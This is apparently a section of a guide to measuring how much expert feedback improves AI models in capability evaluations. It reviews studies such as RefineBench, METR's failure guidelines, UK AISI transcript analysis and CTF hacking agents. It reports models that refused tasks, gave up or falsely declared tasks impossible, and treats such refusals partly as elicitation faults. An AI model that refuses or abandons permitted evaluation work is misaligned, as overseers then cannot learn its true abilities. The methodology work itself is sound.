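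Zhang and colleagues also tested a second small model, trained from Qwen3 8B, and found that giving it the correct final answer helped little, though slightly more than it had helped the first. This model corrected 11.2% of its failures after a verdict alone, 12.2% after a verdict with the answer, and 67.0% after a critique.

Advice about method can produce very large gains, but these are also the hardest to interpret. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), researchers wrote hints by hand to simplify the planning for hard tasks in a simulated workplace. With the hints, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 0.04. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent in a simulation has to buy parts and find someone to wire them into lamps. A hint about where to buy, whom to ask and which stands work well raised one agent's mean from 1.0 to 9.2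 lamps per trial.

The Memphis hint contained much of what another AI agent had needed to find out in the real world, so most of that gain is answer leakage. But more limited feedback would have suited one of the failures without the hint. The agent rejected folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with the budget. An expert could have pointed out the bad comparison in one sentence and left the agent to find its own suppliers.

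### RefineBench: guided and unguided revision

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared guided with unguided revision on a much larger scale, using 34 models. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains, including mathematics (32%), the humanities and social sciences (19%) and law (14%). Many are essay questions from sources such as South Korean university exams and the California bar exam. Each problem comes with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 9.9 on average, for grading the answer.

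A run lasts up to five turns. The model answers, and GPT-4.1 checks the answer against every item on the checklist. In the unguided condition, the model then gets no feedback and decides whether to revise its answer or stop. In the guided condition, it receives the items it failed. The score is the percentage of answers that satisfy the whole checklist, so an answer that meets nine of ten items counts as a failure. The table also includes a third condition, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the full checklist but not which items it had failed.

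| Model and condition | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unguided | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, guided | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, unguided | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, guided | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
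| GPT-5, unguided | 27.5 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5, guided | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, guided | 1.4 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, Gemini scored highest of any model at 31.3%, of which only 1.8 points came from four chances to revise. With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. GPT-5 started well ahead of Opus but finished nearly 20 points behind it, so a model that does better at first does not necessarily make better use of feedback.

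The strict scoring may make these gains look larger than the changes in the answers were. If an answer has an independent 85% chance of meeting each of ten items, it meets all ten only about 20% of the time. Many failed answers could therefore have been one or two items short, and a single well-aimed comment would be enough to make such an answer pass.

Unguided revision worked somewhat better in law, where Opus gained 7.8 points and Gemini 5.0. Lee and colleagues also looked at why DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did not improve. Its written reasoning shrank by 69.7% after the first turn, and in a typical case it mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was consistent instead of looking for another approach.

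Lee and colleagues also tested partial guidance. For a checklist of $N$ items and a chosen ratio, the model receives feedback on only $\lfloor N \times \text{ratio} \rfloor$ of them. At a ratio of 50%, for example, it receives feedback on four items of a nine-item checklist and has to infer the other five. The models accurately fixed the items mentioned in the feedback but still struggled with the rest, so an expert who gives a model two examples of a problem shouldn't expect it to find the others.

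### Finding faults or learning the grading criteria

Lee and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding what to fix, since the models could usually make a correction once they knew about it. But guidance told the model what the graders were looking for as well as where its answer fell short, and the full-checklist condition suggests that knowing the criteria explains part of the result. For Gemini, the final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8% with the criteria alone, and to 94.7% when the model also learned which items it had failed. The criteria alone therefore produced about 70% of the benefit of guidance. For Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding scores were 4.6%, 48.2% and 69.7%, and the share was 67%.

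The criteria can also contain parts of the solution. Most of the source problems came with a reference answer but no checklist, so Lee and colleagues had language models write checklists from the reference answers, then revised them by hand. If an item requires the response to reach a particular number, sending that item back as feedback reveals the number. GPT-4.1 also used the same checklist to choose the feedback and award the score, so a model could score well just by following the grader's feedback.

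Six specialists with doctorates reviewed the checklists and judged 821 of 854 items appropriate, but no human expert commented on a model's answer. A live expert who had never seen the checklist would miss some of its items and raise other points that earned no credit. The 98.4% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of her feedback than to an estimate of it. RefineBench still shows that a strong model with fixed weights can apply specific corrections to long, difficult answers, which is a precondition for rounds of expert feedback to work.

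Researchers use this kind of substitute even when they build tools for experts. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system in which clinicians can approve or correct a model's answers. In the controlled experiment, the researchers replaced the clinicians' corrections with reference answers to 299 questions. They then froze what the system had learned and tested it on 1,201 other questions, a design that would work just as well with live clinicians.

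### When models don't absorb good advice

Guided models improved so reliably in RefineBench that it is easy to forget they might ignore correct feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave five models up to ten rounds of feedback on each problem they got wrong. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science questions and long multiplication. The feedback took one of three forms:

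- a bare statement that the answer was wrong;
- an explanation that the model itself wrote after seeing the correct answer and, where one existed, the worked solution;
- an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the same information.

A filter removed the final answer from the explanations but left the intermediate steps in place.

Scores typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then slowed. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the accuracy an ideal model would reach by making full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of this target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Another model sorted the remaining failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. On the four tasks they report, between 62.8% and 100% of these failures occurred despite clear and accurate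 feedback. Poor feedback accounted for most of the others.

Explanations still beat verdicts by a wide margin. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, compared with about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the figures were 96.5% and about 86%. But GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by its fourth attempt. The 96.5% is therefore poor evidence of scientific skill, and a model that scores 86% after ten rounds of verdicts has been repeating rejected options. In multiple-choice tasks, the models often stuck to one or two options even after being told these were wrong.

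Jiang and colleagues raised scores, though not to the target, by generating 25 answers and discarding any that the feedback had ruled out. They found no link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the length of the reasoning, so the cause remains unknown.

The models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and more recent ones can do much better, at least on simple tasks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, asked 19 models to write text under constraints that a program can check, such as an exact word count with certain phrases included. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded in 17.4%. Larger models did not always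 do better, as Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. In failed runs, the model often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

Following a word count is much easier than accepting that a proof rests on a false lemma, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to expert advice. But the scores do show that language models don't inevitably resist feedback. An evaluator could run a cheap test like this before hiring an expert, because a model that can't act on exact instructions will waste the expert's time.

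### What the critic has to know

Researchers can more easily study what makes a critique useful when they vary only the critic's information. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) varied only this information in a study of training. Small models attempted customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and searched for products in a simulated online store. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, read every step, marked the wrong ones, explained each mistake and wrote a better action. The small models then trained on these comments, which changed their weights, but the comparison between critics is still informative.

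Training on explanations alone beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of model and task, by 5.0 points on average. The average falls to 3.1 points without one combination, where the difference was 17.7. The models apparently learned something from the explanations that they did not learn from the corrected actions.

Zeng and colleagues then varied the information and instructions they gave the critic. The task information included reference actions, the customer's scenario and the evaluation criteria, none of which the small models were given. The detailed instructions described the kinds of action that count as mistakes. The table gives success rates on the airline and shop tasks.

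| What the critic had | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No training on critiques) | 24.5% | 42.4% | 47.8% |
| Neither | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |
| Detailed instructions | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Task information | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Both | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |

Removing the task information from the fully equipped critic cut success by 7.5 points on average. Removing the detailed instructions cut it by only 2.7 points, and most of that drop was in the weakest model. Knowing the task seems to help a critic more than detailed instructions do. This is encouraging for human experts, who bring knowledge of their field, but the task information in this experiment was largely an answer key, which an expert on a truly new problem would not have. If an expert has read a reference solution or the marking criteria, the evaluator should record that, since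 her comments may draw more on those than on her expertise.

### Experiments with live experts

Controlled experiments with live experts are rare, and the clearest example is small and old. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) asked 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, with two people commenting on each program. For each program, GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each human comment and 25 from each of two explanations of its own. The experiment had only one round of feedback.

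| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that worked with GPT-4's feedback | Repairs that worked with human feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.64% | 62.21% | 19.6 |
| Interview | 19.33% | 45.67% | 26.3 |
| Competition | 3.67% | 14.67% | 11.0 |
| Overall | 33.30% | 52.60% | 19.3 |

Both kinds of feedback led to the same number of repair attempts, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. The participants also didn't simply write the code, since only 2 of their 80 comments contained blocks of code or pseudocode. But 23 gave advice about method by suggesting a large change, such as treating the task as a different kind of graph problem.

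Much of the human advantage may have come from more accurate explanations. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. If only accurate explanations led to working repairs, then repairs succeeded at similar rates after accurate explanations from either source, 55.5% for GPT-4's and 57.6% for the humans'. In terms of the net-change formula, people would then have helped mainly through better diagnosis. The assumption about accuracy is crude, however, because GPT-4 could sometimes fix a program despite a bad explanation.

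A current model would probably diagnose errors in its own programs far better than GPT-4 did in 2023, so human feedback would probably add less. Olausson and colleagues also found that weaker models repaired more programs when a stronger model gave the feedback, so a repeat of the experiment would need a strong AI critic as a second comparison. It would also need to record how long participants spent giving feedback, which the original did not.

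Other evidence from programming is observational. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) followed developers working on 33 software issues with Cursor, a coding tool with an AI agent. The developers resolved 14 of the 22 issues on which they gave the agent expert knowledge, and 2 of the 7 on which they gave none. If expert knowledge made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The developers also chose when to share what they knew, and may have shared more on the issues they understood best. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same study, reports 19 developers and describes the agent's lack of their tacit knowledge as the main barrier.

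Some medical studies report large improvements, but their designs leave room for other explanations. *Exploring the potential of AI‐powered applications for clinical decision‐making in gynecologic oncology* compared GPT-4's treatment advice with the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a patient's care. After a round of follow-up questions, the average agreement score rose from 0.24 to 0.64 in 18 gynaecological cases and from 0.47 to 0.84 in 12 breast cases. The questions came after the first answers had been scored against the board's decisions, so they could have hinted at those decisions. For example, a questioner who knows that the board chose chemotherapy can easily hint at it by asking about chemotherapy.

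Feedback from clinicians can also lead to lasting changes in the setup. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analysed 107 comments on an AI agent in a live medical records system. The developers changed the agent in response. The share of comments reporting errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December. These figures don't measure the agent's error rate, and some clinicians may have stopped reporting familiar faults.

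In older models, the effect of even good instructions could fade. In *Programming Chatbots Using Natural Language*, GPT-4 summarised spine scans well for six or seven cases, then its performance dropped sharply until the researchers took it through the instructions again. Improvement after such a reminder is evidence more about the model's memory than about the value of a radiologist's judgement.

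### Judges that miss the improvement

Olausson and colleagues could run tests on every repaired program. Answers in medicine or law often can't be tested this way, and many evaluators instead ask a language model which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried this kind of judge on pairs of revisions. In each pair, the revision made with feedback had removed a planted error, and the one made without feedback had not. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, compared with 80.9% when the weaker Qwen3 8B had written them.

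This is probably because errors that a strong model can't find on its own are also hard for a similar model to detect when it acts as judge. An evaluator who relied on such a judge would underestimate expert feedback in the cases where it supplied something the model lacked. A judge does better when told which fault to look for. When it received a description of the correct fix, its verdicts on the planted errors agreed well with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On feedback from real conversations, where users' complaints were often vague, kappa was only 0.24.

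### Where the gains flatten

Olausson and colleagues tested only one round of feedback, so the evidence on later rounds comes from substitutes for experts. The gains shrank quickly, as they did with the trained critic for code. In RefineBench, four rounds of guidance added 63.0, 12.6, 2.9 and 1.2 points to Claude Opus 4.1's score, so 95% of the total gain came in the first two. Smaller models improved more steadily. Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.5 points in the first round and 3.7 in the fourth.

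*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI supervisors. In one test, GPT-5.4 Nano at high reasoning effort criticised the work it had done at low effort on 30 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 63.3% with a limit of one round, 83.3% with two, and 90.0% with three or four. With a different pair of models on GPQA, accuracy peaked at 73.2% with three rounds and dropped to 67.7% with four. An evaluator who plans two or three rounds of expert feedback would probably get most of the gain on tasks like these.

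An expert with time for ten comments could also spread them over several attempts. When GPT-4 repaired its own code, ten initial programs with one repair each did 5% better than the same number of fresh samples, while two initial programs with ten repairs each did 3% worse. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a varied set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. On the engineering tasks in Frontier-Eng, by contrast, one long chain of revisions did slightly better than many short ones, but every attempt there started from a working design. An expert with a set of failed proofs has no such starting point, and may do better to look for the most promising proof before she comments on any.

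## Running the rounds: from reading failures to changing the setup

To give transferable guidance, an expert has to find faults that recur across many attempts and change the setup so that they stop recurring. The procedure has ten steps:

1. Choose the tasks and the experts.
2. Split the tasks into a few to explore, a set for tuning and a final set that nobody looks at.
3. Write down a rule for when to stop.
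4. Record the model's unaided attempts.
5. Read transcripts of the failures. (A transcript is the full record of the model's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned.)
6. Sort the failures by cause.
7. Make the smallest change likely to fix one cause.
8. Run the tuning tasks again.
9. Log what changed, why, and with what effect.
10. Repeat from step 5 until the rule says stop, then freeze the setup and run the final set.

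These steps combine advice from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents; the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models; and an international network of similar government bodies. None of them wrote the advice specifically for expert rounds.

### Tasks, experts and the split

The tasks should include some that the model fails, or the expert will have nothing to correct. They should also include some easy ones, because failures on easy tasks often point to a fault in the setup.

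Knowledge of the field may not be enough to diagnose a failure. A chemist who reads a wrong answer might blame the model's knowledge of chemistry when the scaffold had cut off half the question. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes "expert probing", in which teams of cybersecurity and AI specialists work with a model to find the upper limit of its abilities. The teams also estimate the minimum human input an AI agent needs to complete a task, which is close to what an evaluator wants to learn from expert rounds. UK AISI considers expert probing a better simulation of a sophisticated attacker than its quick automated tests, but the agenda gives no scores showing how much the experts added.

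The most specific advice on splitting the data comes from *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It suggests an exploratory set of 2 to 5 items for trying things by hand, a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, and an evaluation set of 20–30% for the final score. The sets must not overlap, and evaluators should not look at the evaluation set during tuning. The Network counts tuning and reporting on the same data among the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

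With 40 tasks, this could mean 3 for exploration, 28 for tuning and 9 for the final score. Each final task would then be worth about 11 percentage points, which is too coarse to show a gain of 5. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. For expert rounds, reversing the proportions probably makes sense. An expert may have time to read only a few dozen transcripts, so she would leave much of a large tuning set unread, while the final run needs none of her time. The researchers who tested the system for clinicians also kept most of their questions for the final test.

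The Network's advice covers existing tests with automatic grading. It does not cover assessments that need domain experts, studies of human uplift, or agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, although the Network says many of the same practices apply to agentic evaluations. Keeping the final tasks separate is sound advice for any kind of test, but these percentages were not designed for expert rounds.

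UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is less specific about numbers and focuses more on how researchers run the experiment. Its checklist includes establishing an appropriate baseline, choosing a type of analysis, running a pilot study, preventing data leakage, detecting and fixing egregious failures, exhausting the prompting techniques that might help, and reporting negative results as well as positive ones. Researchers should do much of this before the expert arrives. If nobody has tried asking the model to reason step by step, for example, an expert who suggests it will get credit for a technique the checklist already covered.

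### Reading the attempts

Before anyone reads a transcript, the evaluator should check that the model is working properly. The International Network warns that providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, and that faulty software can degrade it further. It recommends comparing results on the exploratory set with published scores, and recording the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the code. Without these checks, an evaluator might attribute a gain to the expert's feedback when it came from the provider fixing a server.

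The next problem is the volume of transcripts. For the case study in UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, nine models made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity exercises, producing 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noted anything that looked wrong. They then wrote searches and had another language model label messages to find out how common each problem was.

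One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Other models started the task, then declared it impossible or asked the user for help, and stopped using their tools. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although staff had set it to "high". None of this was visible in the pass rates. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model that kept refusing was able to solve the tasks it had never tried.

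The two newest models rarely gave up halfway, so that fault may be fading, but 31% of one model's transcripts still contained a usage policy warning. UK AISI acknowledges that its reviewers had no fixed protocol for choosing transcripts or recording what they saw. An expert needs one even more, since she may remember the most interesting errors better than the most common ones. A simple correction is to read a random sample and then count each fault across all the transcripts. But the counts don't show which faults a different prompt would remove. To learn that, the evaluator has to change the prompt and run the tasks again.

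### Sorting the failures

A failure can come from a limit of the model or a mistake by the evaluator. In 2024, METR proposed guidelines that sort failures into *spurious bottlenecks*, *real bottlenecks* and *trade-offs*, with different rules for each. The guidelines use "dev set" for the tasks used in tuning and "test set" for the final tasks.

| Type of failure | How to recognise it | Example | During tuning | On the final tasks |
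|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks | The agent's code cuts off the instructions | Fix or patch all of them | Fix and re-run, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Real | Has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith effort to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | Has an easy fix here that may cause trouble elsewhere | The model checks every step and runs out of budget | Fix the most important types, or decide to patch them | Patch it if the evaluator chose to during tuning, otherwise leave it |

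A failed run can count as a success because METR wants the score to represent what the model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all that work first. If an attempt fails only because the model asks for permission to continue, someone who stole or misused the model would soon get past that. But METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that the result may overestimate the model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious.

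The distinction matters for expert rounds because, by METR's test, finding spurious failures doesn't require an expert. If such a failure comes from the model's habits, it should appear several times, mostly in the same direction, and an attentive person without domain expertise should be able to detect and correct it. An evaluator can therefore ask a careful non-specialist or another model to correct the spurious failures first, and save the expert's time for the other failures.

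METR treats a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if the missing fact, such as the current date or how a tool works, is generally applicable and a line of text in every prompt would supply it. The failure is real if the model needs a hint specific to one task or lacks expertise in the subject. This distinction rules out instance guidance on a final task, which would repair a real failure at test time. Transferable guidance is allowed if the expert develops it on the tuning tasks.

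In its summary, METR advises against correcting real failures on the final tasks, but its step-by-step instructions let evaluators decide during tuning to patch a particular real failure in both task sets. The summary's stricter rule is safer for a study of expert help, because the expert could otherwise repair the failures that the final tasks are supposed to test.

The label on a failure is also a prediction of how easily it can be fixed. Suppose an expert and the evaluator agree that a model fails because it doesn't understand a concept, but one general sentence in the prompt then fixes the problem on unseen tasks. The failure had an easy fix, although it took an expert to find it. That would be the most interesting result an expert round could produce, so the evaluator should log the label before the re-run to make such cases easy to spot.

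METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation with this method or tested whether the types of failure behave as it expected. It does not appear to have revised the guidelines since, though the International Network's bibliography lists a separate METR page from 2025 on running agent evaluations. The guidelines also allow fine-tuning, but an evaluator who cannot change the model's weights has to address refusals and bad habits through prompts and software, or report that they remain.

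### Making a change and knowing when to stop

A small change makes it easier to see what caused an improvement and gives the expert less room to slip in part of an answer. If an agent runs out of turns just before submitting, the evaluator should try giving it more turns before trying a new scaffold. But some changes work only in combination. A longer plan, for example, may be useless until the agent has enough turns to carry it out. When two changes depend on each other, the evaluator can make both in one round and later test the setup with each one removed in turn.

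The International Network asks evaluators to record what they changed in each round, why they changed it and how it affected the results, including settings they tried and discarded. They should label each run as debugging, tuning or final. Evaluators may vary how the model produces answers to find its best performance, but they should score those answers the same way throughout. If they find a grading error halfway through, they have to regrade the earlier attempts as well, or the new setup will get credit for the better grading.

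Without a stopping rule, an evaluator may be tempted to continue until the score looks good. METR's rule is to continue until every spurious failure has a fix or a patch and the evaluator has dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. An evaluator who pays an expert by the hour will also need a limit on rounds or time. The Network recommends preregistration, which means writing down and reviewing the plan before testing begins. That plan is a good place to set the limit.

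METR suggests some checks to run at the end. A much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones may mean that the changes fit the tuning tasks too closely. Results that vary widely between runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may indicate ambiguous instructions or a lucky guess. The evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to improve it.

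### What people have gained by reworking the setup

Another team did try on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level computer security exercises called "capture the flag" (CTF) challenges, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite the results as a warning about weak elicitation. They write that earlier work reported up to 40% with GPT-4o and that their organisation, Palisade Research, reached 92% after five weeks of work.

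The original paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), instead attributes the 40% to GPT-4, an older model, on all 100 tasks. Palisade excluded 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed. Its best agent also had up to five attempts at each task. The table shows its results on the remaining 85, with percentages rounded down.

| Agent | Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
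|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | GPT-4 | 1 | 40 (47%) |
| Original design | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 (30%) |
| Original design | GPT-4o | 10 | 43 (50%) |
| New design | GPT-4o | 5 | 79 (92%) |
| New design | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 5 | 81 (95%) |

With GPT-4o throughout, the number of solved tasks rose from 26 to 79. If we count the effect of more attempts first, it accounts for 17 of the 53 extra tasks. The new design accounts for at least the other 36, because it had only half as many attempts as the old one. A stronger planning model added two more tasks. The rise can't be due to the newer main model, because GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 in the original design. The improvement with the same model was therefore larger than the widely cited one, and most of it came from people changing the setup.

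Most of what those people noticed had little to do with security. The old design showed the agent only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. Agents often found the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it, and they tried to use programs that weren't installed. The new design fixed these problems, had the model write down a thought before each action, and added a planning step. Turtayev and colleagues then undid some of the changes one at a time. The agent lost 8 of the 81 tasks when they went back to the old way of reading the model's commands, and 3 when they removed the extra software. By METR's definitions, many of the original failures were spurious, and a careful programmer who wasn't a security expert could have found them.

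The study had no held-out set, so the 92% may partly reflect a design that suited those 85 tasks. The models may also have seen some answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got 9 right, although 7 of those tasks may have been easy. In one other case, the agent submitted the answer to a different task.

Later competitions provide a rough test of how well the design transferred. Petrov and Volkov entered an agent of the same type in two events in March 2025. It solved 14 of 20 challenges in the first, which used only cryptography and reverse engineering, and 2 of 62 in the second. About two-thirds of the second set required working with external machines, which Palisade had not built its software to do. The agent solved at most two of the remaining 20 or so, so the harder tasks probably exposed other limits too.

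The competitions tested whether outside teams could get more out of AI models than one organisation could. At the first event, which offered $7,500 in prize money, four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best ranked in the top 5% of 403 teams. One successful team had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another had spent 17, while Palisade reached the same score with Claude Code, a ready-made coding agent, and a suitable prompt. The challenges were too easy to show what difference the extra 483 hours had made. At the second event, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved 5, but the problem with external machines makes that comparison unfair. These results support asking several teams to try, but they don't measure human insight, because the competitions compared whole agents and included no automatic search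 for a better design.

Grading errors can hide ability too. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, the team behind a leaderboard of AI agents describes what happened after a researcher, Nicholas Carlini, questioned one of its results. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold and 78% with one based on Claude Code. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one that had become impossible raised the score to 95%. The team appears to have rechecked only answers marked wrong, which could raise the score but not lower it.

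Carlini's scaffold did not suit every model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% with it, compared with 51% with the team's scaffold. Nearly all of these scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard come from a single run, so some of the difference may be luck. Still, an expert's improvements may not carry over to the next model, so the evaluator should test them again.

The gain also depends on how good the first setup was. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with the developers' own, measuring how long a task, in human working time, a model could complete. Claude Code did not beat METR's scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5, although it had nearly doubled that model's score on CORE-Bench, and OpenAI's Codex did not beat them for GPT-5. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, however, the Center for AI Safety found that Codex improved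 on a plain command-line scaffold for programming tasks, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy by 4.2 points and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano's by 14.7.

### Three rounds with a statistician

An invented example shows how an evaluator can use the log to separate these influences. She wants to know how well a model analyses data from clinical trials, so she generates 64 artificial datasets with known treatment effects and asks the model to estimate each effect and its margin of error. She uses 4 datasets for exploration, 20 for tuning and 40 for the final score. The model makes five attempts at each task and, without help, gets 46 of the 100 tuning attempts right.

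A statistician reads 12 of the 54 failed attempts, chosen at random, and a program searches the others for the faults she finds. The plan allows three rounds or four hours of her time, whichever comes first. She may change the general setup but may not comment on any one dataset.

| Log entry | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Average blood pressures above 200, because the model read the missing-value code 999 as a measurement | Margins of error too small, because the model counted four visits by one patient as four patients | Treatment effects too small, because the model adjusted for weight measured after treatment began |
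| Suspected cause | The scaffold cut off the data dictionary, which explains the codes | The model didn't check what each row represented | The model didn't check when each measurement took place |
| Type, recorded before the re-run | Spurious | Real | Real |
| Change | Supply the whole dictionary | Tell the model to state what one row represents and choose a method that fits | Make the model justify every variable in writing |
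| Wrong to right | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| Right to wrong | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Correct attempts out of 100 | 46 → 66 | 66 → 77 | 77 → 75 |
| Statistician's time | 90 minutes | 70 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Decision | Keep | Keep | Undo, because the model ran out of budget on long datasets |

The statistician's instruction in round 2 concerns method and isn't specific to any dataset, so the evaluator can test whether it transfers. In round 3, the written justifications corrected the fault the statistician had seen, but on datasets with many variables they used up the budget. She notes in the log that a shorter instruction might have worked better, but the evaluator stops because the plan allowed three rounds.

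The evaluator now freezes the setups and runs each on the 40 final tasks, for 200 attempts per setup. The original setup gets 94 right (47%), the setup after round 1 gets 124 (62%), and the setup after round 2 gets 140 (70%). The total gain is 23 points, compared with 31 on the tuning tasks, so about a quarter of the improvement did not carry over.

Of those 23 points, 15 came from restoring the data dictionary. Under METR's rules, the evaluator would have fixed that fault anyway, so the statistician's contribution should be measured from 62%. Her advice about rows and patients added the other 8 points on datasets she had never seen. The log can't show whether an automatic prompt search with the same 20 tuning tasks would have found a similar instruction.

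## Testing whether the expert made the difference

The evaluator has to run an automatic prompt search to learn whether it would have matched the statistician. Her 8 points might also have come from extra attempts, a second look at the work, or careful reading that needed no statistics. Testing each explanation requires its own comparison group, or *arm*.

### Seven arms

All the arms start with the same model, original setup and failed attempts, but differ in what happens next. The table shows how each arm works for comments on the problem at hand (instance guidance) and for changes to the setup (transferable guidance).

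| Arm | After a failed attempt | When tuning the setup | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The model starts afresh | Nobody changes anything, but the model gets more attempts | More tries were enough |
| Self-critique | The model reviews its own attempt | The model edits its own setup | Another look at the work was enough |
| AI critic | Another model comments | A search program or another model edits the setup | Any competent criticism would do |
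| Generic human comment | "This is wrong. Check each step and try again." | A person adds stock advice written in advance | The model only needed to hear that it was wrong, or to take more care |
| Non-expert | A careful outsider comments | The outsider edits the setup | Attentive reading was enough |
| Expert | The expert comments | The expert edits the setup | – |
| Expert alone | The expert solves the problem without the model | The expert solves a sample of the final tasks | The result reflects the expert's own ability |

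The generic comment, which looks like advice but contains nothing specific to the model's attempt, works as a placebo. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compares novices with and without access to language models, and notes that no placebo exists for this treatment because people know whether they have a model to talk to. Expert feedback is easier to imitate. All comments should arrive in the same format and without identifying the author, since a model might defer more readily to "a professor of statistics" than to an unnamed reviewer.

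Few evaluators can afford to run many tasks in every human arm, but the automatic arms are cheap enough to run on every task. If there is money for only one human arm besides the expert, adding a non-expert arm is better for testing a claim that expertise matters, while running the expert arm alone is better for a claim about what the model can do.

### The gain from trying again

The commonest false gain needs no feedback at all. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 30% of the time and has just failed it. The chance that it succeeds at least once in five more tries is

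$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

If an expert comments before each of those tries but her comments don't help, the model will still fail and then succeed 83% of the time. Over 40 such problems, she would appear to have helped the model solve about 33.

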